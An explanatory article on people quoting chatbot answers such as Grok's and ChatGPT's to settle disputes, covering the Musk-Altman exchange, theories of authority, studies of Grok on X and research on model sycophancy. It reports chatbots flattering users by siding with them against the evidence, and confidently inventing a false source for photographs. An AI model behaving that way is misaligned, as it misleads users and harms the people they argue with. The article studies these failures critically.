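# Citing an AI system's judgment to settle disputes between people

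## What it means to cite an AI's verdict in a dispute

Citing an AI's verdict means quoting an AI system's output to other people as a reason to treat a disputed question as settled. The systems are mostly chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer typed questions in prose. Users of the social network X bring its built-in chatbot, Grok, into arguments between strangers. Some American judges have quoted chatbots in opinions about what a word means, and a court ruled in 2026 on US officials' use of ChatGPT's answers to justify cancelling grants. An output becomes a verdict only when somebody treats it as deciding the question.

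A public quarrel on 12 August 2025 included most of the elements of citing an AI's verdict in a dispute. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, accused Apple of making it impossible for any AI company except OpenAI to reach first place in its App Store. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he had heard allegations that Musk manipulated X to help his own companies and harm competitors. An X user then asked Grok which of them was right. Grok's answer, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Grok Sides with Altman as ChatGPT Backs Musk in Bizarre AI Showdown* (2025), began "Based on verified evidence, Sam Altman is right." It cited the success of the rival apps DeepSeek and Perplexity in the App Store that year, and 2023 reports that Musk had directed changes to X's algorithm to boost his own posts. It ended "Hypocrisy noted." OpenAI reposted the answer from ChatGPT's official account with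 the comment "good bot".

Musk retaliated with a screenshot from ChatGPT, which he captioned "There you have it". The prompt, as transcribed by NDTV (2025), was "Who is more trustworthy? Sam Altman or Elon Musk", followed by "You can pick only one and output only their name." ChatGPT's output was "Elon Musk". The instruction did not allow it to answer "neither" or "it depends on what", or to give a reason.

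Other people got different answers when they asked different questions. A pro-Musk account asked Grok and Google's Gemini which man was more trustworthy, and both named Musk, so Grok's output had favoured each man within a day. The two prompts were different questions, because the less trustworthy man could still be right about the App Store, but IBTimes UK treated them as the same. Earlier that year, Windows Central had asked a looser question about which man to trust. Grok went through the merits of both and leaned towards Musk only "if forced", while ChatGPT, according to the article's headline, chose neither.

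Altman had done the same around the 2024 US presidential election. According to Outlook Business' *Propaganda Machine?*, he answered Musk's complaints about left-wing bias by posting both chatbots' replies to a prompt about Trump and Harris. The prompt required a choice first and reasons afterwards.

None of this settled their dispute. Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins went to trial in 2026, and Altman had to answer the question of his trustworthiness in person. Gaydio reported that when he was asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied "I do not think so". Musk lost, and later spent a weekend calling Altman a "scammer" on X, according to The Next Web's *‘Scam Altman’*.

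### Who takes part

Five parties matter when someone cites an AI's verdict in a dispute. The asker words the question and puts it to the system. The citer shows the answer to other people. The opponent is the person the citer uses it against, and the audience is everyone whose opinion the citer hopes to influence. The operator configures the system and controls how it produces or presents its answers.

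One person can hold several of these positions. With the ChatGPT screenshot, Musk was both asker and citer, Altman was the opponent, and Altman's company was the operator. With the Grok answer, the asker was a bystander, according to The Express Tribune's *ChatGPT mocks Elon Musk as Grok sides with Sam Altman* (2025), and OpenAI became a citer only by reposting the answer. Musk, whom the answer criticised, controlled the operator, xAI.

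Both verdicts stung largely because they went against the operator's interest. Such an answer looks like an admission, much like an employee's testimony against an employer. It is at least some evidence that nobody rigged that particular answer in the operator's favour. But an admission carries weight because the person making it knows the facts and would rather not concede them, and Altman neither chose the words "Elon Musk" nor knew that they were coming. Musk called Grok's answer false and defamatory, blamed its reliance on "legacy media", and said a fix was under way. He also argued that leaving the answer up, when blocking it would have been easy, was evidence of X's integrity.

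### Consulting, quoting and agreeing to be bound

Someone who asks a chatbot for help thinking through a question can push back, ask for sources and drop the answer if it doesn't hold up. They are also usually the first to suffer if the answer is bad. When someone quotes the answer against an opponent, the opponent has had no say in the choice of system or the wording of the question, and the audience sees only what the citer chose to show. If both sides agree to accept a particular system's answer before either knows what it is, they are using a form of arbitration, and its fairness depends on the terms. Criticism of one of these uses often doesn't apply to the others. For example, a screenshot of a one-name answer is poor evidence against Altman, but that is no reason to avoid asking ChatGPT about antitrust law.

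Most public use of Grok looks closer to consultation. *Asking Grok* (2026) sorted users' requests on X by intent and classed 36.6% as requests for information, 17.8% as attempts to verify a claim and 12.5% as debate, in which the user challenged a view or wanted supporting arguments. These categories overlap in public threads, though, because others can see a request to verify an opponent's claim as soon as it is posted. *@GrokSet* (2026) found that users often called on Grok as an arbiter in polarised debates.

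People can also end up citing an AI when they only meant to consult it. "Appeal to aithority", a March 2025 post on the programming blog ploeh, describes how the resident expert on a Danish radio programme about language did not know the answer to a listener's question, asked ChatGPT, and read the reply on air, remarking that it sounded plausible. The blogger thinks the right answer was that nobody knows, but listeners heard a chatbot's guess backed by the expert's reputation.

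### What the dispute is about

Grok's answer in August 2025 combined several kinds of question. Whether DeepSeek and Perplexity had reached high positions in the App Store is a question of fact that anyone could check, and Axios' *Musk-Altman rivalry devolves into lawsuit threats, insults in social media brawl* reported that they had. Whether Apple's conduct amounted to an "antitrust violation", as Musk put it, depends partly on facts and partly on what the term means. "Hypocrisy noted" is a judgment about who behaved badly. The underlying dispute was over who gets the top places in the App Store.

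What an AI's verdict can contribute depends on the kind of dispute. On a question of fact, the verdict can be right or wrong, and other evidence can expose an error. On the meaning of words, a model may itself hold evidence of usage because it was built from an enormous amount of ordinary writing, which is why some judges have taken an interest. Blame is harder to judge because it requires each side's account of events and a standard of conduct, and the asker typically supplies one account and no standard. When the dispute is over who gets what, even full knowledge of the facts leaves open which considerations should count and who has the right to decide. *@GrokSet* points out that Grok's replies carry authority because users perceive them as neutral, and that users then apply them to questions that have no neutral answer.

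### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

The core of a chatbot is a language model, a very large statistical model of text. In training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it is good at predicting which words come next in text written by people. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers then shapes its manner and habits, including a tendency to agree with the person asking.

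The model receives a user's question along with other text, starting with the operator's system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users normally can't see. Many chatbots also fetch web pages and add their contents, and the choice of pages can decide the answer. Musk's complaint about "legacy media" was about this step. An AI may also have written the pages. 80 Level's *Tests Show That ChatGPT Uses Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia as Source* reports on tests by The Guardian in which GPT-5.2, then the model behind ChatGPT, cited Musk's AI encyclopedia Grokipedia nine times over more than a dozen questions.

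Details of the user's wording that ought to be irrelevant can affect an AI's verdict. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange mentions research showing that models' answers to multiple-choice questions change with the position of the options. Musk's prompt listed Altman first, and nobody can tell from the screenshot whether the reverse order would have changed the result.

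Finally, the verdict depends partly on chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a prompt gives "Altman" a probability of 70% and "Musk" 30%. Someone who asks six times then has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of seeing "Musk" at least once. A screenshot of one answer looks the same whether that answer had a probability of 30% or 99%. The ploeh blog raises the worry that the person citing the answer may have asked five or six times before getting one they liked, and adds that a screenshot may leave out earlier instructions that nudged the system.

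### When it is reasonable to lean on an authority

Citing someone who knows better is an old move, and logic textbooks long filed it among the fallacies. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, took a more forgiving view. Douglas Walton, a philosopher who spent much of his career on everyday argument, held that appeals to expert opinion are often reasonable but always defeasible, meaning that the conclusion stands for now and falls if the right objection turns up. In his scheme a source E is an expert in some subject, a proposition A belongs to that subject, and E asserts A; therefore A, tentatively. Six critical questions test the argument:

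- Expertise: how credible is E as an expert?
- Field: is E an expert in the field to which A belongs?
- Opinion: what exactly did E assert, and does it imply A?
- Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable?
- Consistency: do other experts agree?
- Backup evidence: does E's assertion rest on evidence?

Who must supply evidence depends on the question. Walton and his colleagues built the scheme into Carneades, a computer system for modelling arguments. In Carneades, if a challenger merely asks for backup evidence, the person citing the source must provide it or the argument fails. A charge that the source is unreliable, or that other experts disagree, has no effect until the challenger supports it. In practice, this division is uneven for chatbots, because anyone can ask what a verdict is based on, but evidence about the system's reliability in a given exchange is largely held by the operator,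 who has the system prompt, and the user, who has the full conversation.

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can count as an expert. Lange argues that some AI systems could count as authorities because they are demonstrably more reliable than the user in some domain, whether or not machines can have beliefs. He expects few current systems to qualify, but says narrow, clinically validated medical imaging tools come close. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. Replying to a similar denial, Majszak and Sartori argue that a system can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that something can be partly an instrument and partly an expert. For someone facing a quoted verdict, the system's reliability on that kind of question matters more than whether it is called an expert or an authority.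 A Forum AI study reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) is discouraging for political disputes, since nearly 36% of answers about elections across four leading chatbots contained at least one factual error. The study measured news questions in the first half of 2026, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for arithmetic or chemistry.

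It is hard to say what field a general-purpose chatbot is an expert in, because it answers questions on any subject in much the same tone. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that this fluency creates a strong impression of professional authority, but that the models lack the knowledge specialists pick up from one another face to face and use to dismiss fringe claims quickly. A question such as "who is more trustworthy?" may not belong to any field of expertise.

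The opinion question, whether the source actually said what is attributed to it, can be easier to answer for a chatbot than for a human expert. Its output is text, so a person citing it can reproduce it exactly, which most people don't do when they repeat what a doctor told them. Doing this properly requires the whole conversation. The trustworthiness question is different for a model because honesty and conscientiousness in the human sense may not apply to it, and doubts about its bias become doubts about the people who configured the system and wrote the prompt.

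As evidence of consistency, Musk's supporter pointed to three chatbots that gave the same answer. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three human experts who had worked separately, because the models learned from much the same internet and may retrieve the same pages. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025) likens reliance on such systems to the fallacy of appeal to popularity, since the models echo ideas that are common in their training data. That seems too strong as a general rule (ideas are often common because they are true), but it fits a question about two celebrities' reputations.

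The two verdicts of 12 August differ most in their supporting evidence. Grok's answer named apps and reports that a reader could look up, while Musk's prompt excluded anything of the kind. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) grades how 14 models support their replies when a user disagrees, on a scale that runs from bare assertion, through reasoning and generic appeals to authority, to a named source. The better a chatbot supports its answer, the less the person citing it needs the chatbot, because they could cite the evidence directly. Citing the chatbot strengthens the argument only when the audience can't or won't check the evidence.

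Deferring to an AI system's verdict can be sensible. The strongest argument for deferring is that if a source is reliably better than you on some question, mixing in your own hunches will tend to make you wrong more often, so you should replace your reasons with its answer. Lange calls the AI version of this view preemptionism and rejects it in favour of treating the output as one weighty reason among others. On Lange's account, a user should defer by default to a system that has earned authority, but hold back when the question lies outside its validated domain, when there are signs of bias or recurring error, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when the user knows something the system probably did not take into account. These conditions largely overlap with Walton's questions, and someone who presents an AI's verdict with "There you have it" gives the other person no chance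 to raise them.

People seem slow to raise such questions. Walton described a halo effect around experts that makes anyone who challenges them look presumptuous. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that users treat chatbots as authorities in a way they do not treat clocks, maps or calculators, perhaps because they believe the models can reach more certain conclusions than they can.

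### Why an impersonal answer appeals

Walton's questions test whether an appeal to authority is sound. They don't explain why a chief executive with millions of followers, or an agency with legal powers, would want a machine's word as well as their own. The historian Theodore Porter studied an older case of the same wish, the use of official figures. In *Trust in Numbers*, first published in 1995, Porter (2020) questioned the common explanation that numbers have prestige in public life because they worked so well in physics and chemistry. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) argued instead that people insist on impersonal rules in response to distrust. Elites with secure standing can expect people to accept their judgment, but officials under suspicion find that theirs looks like favouritism, so they retreat to procedures that seem to leave them no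 choice.

Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business, sent representatives to congressional hearings to attack the figures, and made the Corps explain its sampling, freight forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. The Corps spelled out its methods in detail mainly because of this pressure.

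Impersonal methods did not always settle disputes. The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build the same large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the decision depend on the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits, but the agencies calculated that balance differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open political fight lasted more than a decade. Afterwards, a uniform method for all agencies seemed to be the only way to avoid another such fight.

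The attraction of a chatbot's verdict fits Porter's account. Musk and Altman were each accusing the other of dishonesty, so neither could easily convince the other's supporters, and each side could point to an answer it had not written. But the officials in Porter's history gained credibility by giving up discretion. Porter adds that plenty of judgment survived beneath the appearance of routine, but once the Corps had a published method, it could not easily pick a new one for each dam. Someone who cites a chatbot gives up much less, because they can still choose the system, the wording, the number of attempts and whether to post the result. Altman also had only a two-word answer to examine, whereas the railways could question the Corps about its interest rates.

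## How people call on chatbots in public arguments

On X, a user can tag Grok in the middle of an argument, and anyone who opens the thread can read both the question and the answer. This makes the exchange easier to inspect than a screenshot of a chatbot conversation. Researchers can read these threads too, so much of the evidence on how people bring chatbots into disputes comes from X.

### What happens when a user tags Grok

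A user on X who doubts a post about crime figures can reply to it with "@grok is this true?" X passes the question to the Grok model with text from the thread, and the model can also draw on other posts on X. The answer appears as a public post beneath the question, where other people can argue with it, tag Grok with their own questions, or take a screenshot to use elsewhere. X made the service free in March 2025, according to the Digital Forensic Research Lab's study *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025).

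Someone who tags Grok on X may get no answer. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found in *Grok in the Wild* that Grok replied to about 62% of the posts that tagged it between August and November 2025. Wack and Warren (2026) note in *Fact-check?* that by October 2026, X was limiting Grok's replies at busy times to paying Premium subscribers.

If an answer does come, few people see it. Half of the Grok replies that Mei and colleagues sampled had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that started the threads had a median of 39,304. This is partly because the typical tag came 7.8 hours after the original post, when most readers had moved on. The replies' position in the thread also limits their audience. *Asking Grok*, which covers 169,137 prompt-reply pairs from March to May 2025, found that 79.8% of the prompts were replies inside existing threads and that the median answer got 44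 views. The audience is largely the asker and whoever is still arguing, unless somebody with a following reposts the answer, as OpenAI did with "good bot".

The same study found that 76.8% of users prompted Grok only once. The true share is probably lower, because the study used a sample of Grok's replies, and a user who appears in it once may have prompted Grok many other times. The study classed 18.6% of prompts from users who appeared more than once as debate, compared with 10.3% of prompts from the rest.

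### Referee, ally or opponent

Mei and colleagues collected 41,735 English-language exchanges with Grok over three months, about 500 a day. For each one they kept Grok's reply, the post that asked for it and up to two earlier posts for context. They read samples, agreed on categories, and then had Google's Gemini models sort the full set. An exchange could fall into several categories. Users requested information in 51% of the exchanges and a fact-check in 21.7%. They wanted Grok to support their own argument in 18.9% and argued with Grok in 13.5%.

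The researchers also gave each exchange a single role, according to what the user seemed to expect of Grok. The commonest, at 34.6%, was "oracle", a general source of information. Four others matter for disputes:

- **Truth arbiter (11.2%)**: Grok decides a contested question, such as whether a picture is AI-generated or whether a rumour of Donald Trump's death is true.
- **Advocate (19.4%)**: Grok backs the user's side. One user had Grok explain the idiom "birds of a feather flock together", then asked how it applied to people in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book.
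- **Adversary (12.2%)**: Grok's answer goes against a user, who disputes it, sometimes at length.
- **Stooge (5%)**: users attack Grok as a poor imitation of intelligence or as somebody's mouthpiece. Some blamed Musk, and others blamed the mainstream media or left-wing ideology.

Users treated Grok as an advocate considerably more often than as a referee. The exact gap is uncertain because the human coders often disagreed about whether a user wanted information or support for an argument. As one would expect, the advocate role was more common among users whose profiles centred on political identity (31.4% of exchanges) than among cryptocurrency and "Web3" enthusiasts (7.5%).

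Users can keep only the favourable answers in a public thread, but this is harder than in a private chat. When Mei and colleagues tried to retrieve Grok's replies again after 48 hours, 15% were no longer available, and spot checks showed that in most cases the user's question was gone too. Nobody knows how many of those users were hiding an unwelcome verdict, and some may just have been tidying up.

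Grok often gives unwelcome verdicts. Mei and colleagues remark that they saw little sycophancy, meaning agreement with users who were wrong, and that Grok frequently defended its answers with phrases such as "I stand by the facts". This may somewhat reassure an opponent who suspects that Grok will side with whoever tags it. However, the researchers based the remark on reading about a thousand threads and did not measure how often Grok agreed with users who were wrong. Such agreement is easy to miss because it doesn't start a quarrel.

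Opponents can also call on a chatbot of their own. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes a dispute from March 2025 over a comparison between the states of Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. Someone asked Grok to check the original post, Grok endorsed it, and the woman who wrote it replied to her critics with a screenshot of the answer. Another user asked Perplexity, a rival AI search service with its own bot on X, and it also endorsed the claim. Perplexity's response changed when someone reworded the question, and a more detailed prompt from yet another user produced an explanation of why the comparison might mislead. By then the users were arguing about which question to ask, which the bots could not settle.

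People's choice of chatbot follows party lines to some extent. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied English-language requests for fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans. Someone who cites Grok in an argument across party lines may therefore be citing the chatbot the other side favours less. A survey experiment in the same paper also found that responses to Grok's fact-checks split by party when people knew the source.

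The paper's title, sample and some of its results have since changed. The fifth and latest version, *Fact-checking using AI*, dates from September 2026. Wack and Warren report that it counts 1,555,275 requests and that the partisan split remains.

### Speed and coverage

Asking Grok has advantages over waiting for people to check a claim. X's older system, Community Notes, lets users write corrections, but a note appears under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. That agreement takes time, and most notes never get it.

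Wack and Warren compared Grok with Community Notes on X. They drew a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", yielding 47,899 queries. Their main comparison covers the 29,294 posts that were still online and had started a thread. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the posts ever displayed a Community Note, at a median of 7.3 hours after the first query to Grok. For 84.4% of the posts, nobody had written a note of any kind, so the practical alternative to Grok's verdict was no public check on X.

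Grok also covers accurate posts, which the other systems mostly neglect. X's rules bar it from displaying notes that say a post is *not* misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X displayed none of them. Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims either, and only 8% of the verdicts in a large collection from 39 organisations were "true". Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear true or false verdict, it rated 51.4% "true". Those are Grok's own verdicts, so they don't establish that half of the doubted posts were accurate. But people do wrongly dismiss true claims as fake, and Grok can quickly support someone who has posted a true claim, which Community Notes cannot do.

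Some people who ask a chatbot "is this true?" aren't looking for an answer. Wack and Warren used the AI model Claude to classify each query by sincerity, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no real question. Many users tag Grok under a post to mock the post's author, and Grok's answer hardly matters for that purpose.

Grok's replies appear quickly because they skip the vote by human raters that gives a Community Note its credibility. X now also accepts notes written by AI programs, but these go through the same vote. Columbia Journalism Review found one AI-written note that said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, although he was then in his second term. The raters kept it off the site.

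Grok's answers can also depend on Community Notes, the slower system. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X, and users asked Grok about it hundreds of times. DFRLab found that Grok's answers became more accurate once a Community Note appeared under the video. Grok began citing the note within about a minute and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. If people stop writing notes because Grok seems to make them unnecessary, Grok will have fewer notes to draw on.

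There are signs that Grok is drawing people away from Community Notes on X. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reported in January 2026 on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected Community Notes activity forward from the three months before Grok's launch on X. In the three months after the launch, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. A projection from three months of data can't rule out other causes, and Community Notes has been in gentle decline anyway. *Asking Grok* found no significant link between how often users tagged Grok on a post and whether that post later received a helpful note.

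### Fewer personal attacks

Correcting a stranger in public often invites abuse, and tagging Grok may be a way to avoid it. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections that people wrote in their own voice with 50 that they made through Grok, each set split evenly across five subjects, including vaccines, climate change and election denial. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on the person who made them, compared with none of those made through Grok.

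Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. With no attacks in 50 randomly chosen cases, the underlying rate is unlikely to be above about 6%. If Grok does have this effect, the benefit would be considerable, because fear of abuse keeps people from challenging false claims.

But the study can't show that using Grok caused the difference, because Caramancion observed what people had already done instead of assigning them to a method. Those who chose Grok may have been politer, or may have been writing to calmer people. The two groups also weren't doing quite the same thing, because asking Grok whether a claim was true could count as a correction, depending on the context. Asking that question is much less provoking than telling someone they're wrong, whoever answers it.

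The way Caramancion selected the corrections may matter too, because each one needed at least one reply. A reply to a correction in someone's own voice usually came from another person, but for a tag, Grok's automatic answer might have been enough. Caramancion does not say whether that answer counted. If it did, it is quite possible that some of the Grok corrections received no human response, hostile or friendly, given how few people see these exchanges.

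Finally, the count included only attacks on the person making the correction, not insults aimed at Grok, and the stooge role shows that Grok gets many of those. If people insult Grok instead of the user who tagged it, that user is still better off, but it doesn't mean that the people doing the insulting accepted the correction. A better test would randomly assign volunteers to post the same correction either in their own words or through Grok, and count human replies as well as attacks.

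### How often the verdicts are right

Renault and colleagues compared Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers they hired. The comparison changed noticeably between versions of their paper.

| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking requests counted | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
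| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In February, the bot agreed with professionals significantly less often than the professionals agreed with each other. In the larger September sample, the two rates were almost equal. The September figures, which again come from Wack and Warren's summary, are for Grok-3, which xAI has since replaced.

The ratings had three levels (true, uncertain and false), so a "false" from Grok and an "uncertain" from a fact-checker counted as a disagreement. An agreement rate of 57.9% therefore does not mean that Grok was wrong the other 42.1% of the time. The posts were also hard to judge, and two professional fact-checkers differed about four times in ten. On this evidence, Grok's verdict deserved about as much weight as one fact-checker's opinion, which is enough to take it seriously but not to treat it as final.

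Wack and Warren got higher figures by checking Grok against another model, Perplexity. In a sample of posts from early 2026, Perplexity confirmed 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, excluding posts it could not resolve. Wack and Warren warn that these rates overstate accuracy wherever both models make the same mistake. In the February version of their paper, Renault and colleagues had put the two bots' agreement at only 52.6%, with opposite verdicts of "true" and "false" on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated.

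Averages like these are a poor guide to a single answer about a breaking story, as the airport video shows. The man who posted it insisted that it was real and challenged others to check it with Grok. When he tagged Grok himself, the answer contradicted him. Other users kept asking, and Grok replied 312 times in total. Some replies confirmed that the airport had been hit and others denied it, sometimes within the same minute, and some placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Before the Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. People on either side could cite a reply already in the thread without having to ask Grok again.

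Grok did better on another rumour from the same week, that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 answers and found that Grok consistently said the claim could not be verified. This rumour may have been easier to handle because it was a claim in words, while the airport question depended on judging a video.

Mistakes about images continued into 2026. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Grok had placed a real video from Tehran in Italy, citing supposed Italian flags. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, strongly advises against trusting Grok for a one-off check on fast-moving news or pictures of conflict, but accepts that its assessments may be more right than wrong over large numbers of posts. People in an argument usually need a one-off check, often on that kind of material.

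### The National Guard photographs

A verdict is easier to check if it names its source. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred only to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no sourcing at all. So in about seven cases out of ten, an opponent who asked for the basis of the verdict would have had to go back to Grok or start a new search. Claude sorted the answers into these categories, and the human check that Wack and Warren report covered the verdicts, not the sourcing.

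Even a precise source can be false. In June 2025, President Trump sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles in response to protests over immigration raids. On 9 June California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two photographs of soldiers asleep on a crowded floor, which the San Francisco Chronicle had published that day. He accused Trump of sending the troops without food, water or anywhere to sleep. Tuquero (2025) reconstructed what happened next in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*, a report for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact.

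One of the first people to reply to Newsom asked why the pictures were so grainy and attached a screenshot of an analysis by ChatGPT. According to the analysis, the photographs showed troops at Kabul's airport during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. It gave a title for the set and listed the picture as taken on 19 August 2021 and posted three days later on DVIDS, a US military image service.

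Other users then turned the claim against Newsom. One accused him of "posting pictures of Biden's failed retreat from Afghanistan". Another replied by video to a Democratic influencer who had shared the photographs, citing a screenshot of an analysis as proof. If the verdict had been right, it would have been a strong rebuttal, because it made Newsom look dishonest and shifted the blame from Trump to Biden.

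Grok made a similar mistake. beSpacific's *AI Chatbots Are Making LA Protest Disinformation Worse* quotes WIRED's account of a user who asked Grok where one of the photographs came from. Grok answered that the photographs probably came from Afghanistan in 2021 and that no credible evidence connected them to Los Angeles. When someone else pointed to the Chronicle, Grok replied that it had checked the newspaper's claims and that the pictures were still likely from 2021, but "probably the U.S. Capitol". But the Daily Dot reports that Grok told another user the images were real and from Los Angeles.

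The ChatGPT verdict would have passed a quick check against Walton's questions. It was definite and cited a suitable archive, and a second chatbot seemed to have given the same year independently. Grok's second answer should still have raised suspicion, because it changed the location from Kabul to Washington but kept the date. That is hard to explain if Grok had got the date by finding the original picture.

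Looking up the source exposed the error. PolitiFact searched DVIDS for the dates and places in question and found neither photograph. Reverse image searches, which look for other copies of a picture online, turned up nothing from before 9 June. The detail that had made the ChatGPT analysis persuasive also made it easy to disprove once someone checked, but people had already been using the verdict against Newsom.

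The woman who posted the ChatGPT screenshot did her own reverse image search and found the photographs in the Chronicle. She wrote that they were clearly not from Afghanistan, and that she hadn't meant to start "picture-gate". She had only wanted to know why a photograph taken in the last two days was so grainy.

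## How the asker shapes the answer

Anyone who opens a thread on X can read the question Grok was asked. Mei and colleagues saw little sign of Grok agreeing there with users who were wrong. In private disputes, the opponent usually has less information. For example, one spouse might describe a quarrel to ChatGPT alone, and the other would learn only the answer.

An AI system's answer can favour the asker for three reasons unrelated to who is right. The asker may have given a one-sided account, the model may be sycophantic and side with the asker, or the asker may have received several answers and quoted only the favourable one. Fixing one of these problems often leaves the others in place. An impartial model will still misjudge a quarrel if the asker leaves out the other side of it. A full account doesn't help much if the model sides with whoever is described as "me" in the prompt.

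### Only one account

Anthropic (2026), in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, found that its chatbot Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people brought it personal problems, but in 25% of those about relationships. An automatic classifier judged this by checking whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. Anthropic describes a common pattern in which Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account.

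It's debatable whether that pattern is sycophancy. If the user's account makes the other person look terrible, "they were wrong" may be a fair reading of it. The mistake is to treat the account as complete, whereas a careful human adviser would point out that they had heard only one side.

Askers also argue with answers they dislike. According to Anthropic, people pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects, sometimes by criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Some of that gap may come from the subject, because relationship conversations had more pushback and more sycophancy. But *Sweet Talkers* (2026), which tested models' advice on romantic situations told from opposing perspectives, found that the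 difference between the two sides' answers was modest at first and widened in follow-up turns. Someone who quotes the last answer in a long conversation may therefore be quoting an answer that their own arguing led the model to give.

### How often models side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgments with people's in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11,587 prompts from three collections to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They measured how often each model affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no clear position.

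One collection came from Reddit's forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the poster was at fault. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the vote had gone against the poster. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases. One-sided storytelling can't explain this, because the Reddit users read the same one-sided posts and still judged the posters to be at fault.

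The other collections were less like disputes. On 3,027 general requests for advice, models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than people, who endorsed them 39% of the time. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature, models endorsed the conduct 47% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that overall, models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. This figure seems to be in percentage points, since 49 is about the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a ratio would be undefined for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero by design.

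A model might also affirm these posters because its moral standards are laxer than Reddit's. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, controlled for this by comparing each model with itself. They took 200 posts from the same forum and asked seven models to comment on the narrator's actions. Then they sent each model the same text as if the user had written it. Models that had judged the narrator to be in the wrong dropped that judgment for the user in between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama) of cases. Changes in the other direction were much rarer, at 4% for Llama and none for Claude.

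These figures probably include some tact as well as sycophancy. The first version of the prompt asked for an evaluation, but the second contained only the post, so a model might have responded with sympathy because nothing outside the post asked for a judgment. The study also counted a reply as favourable if it didn't imply that the user had done wrong, which includes evasion as well as endorsement. But a person who wants something to quote can still use a sympathetic reply that leaves out the criticism. Telling the model about the user's recent mood widened the gap for most models. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects, and people fighting with a spouse are presumably often distressed.

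### What agreement does to the asker

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit dilemmas where Reddit users had voted against the poster but GPT-4o's response had supported the poster. They read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or matched the Reddit vote. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model whose replies either affirmed or criticised them. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to take steps such as apologising or changing their behaviour.

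| Experiment | People | Belief in being right, affirmed vs. criticised | Willingness to repair, affirmed vs. criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

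The effects were smallest for real conflicts, as one might expect, because people know more about their own quarrels than about an imagined one and have often already made up their minds. Half a point on willingness to repair is still a large effect for a single conversation. Cheng and colleagues also found that, in messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those the AI had affirmed.

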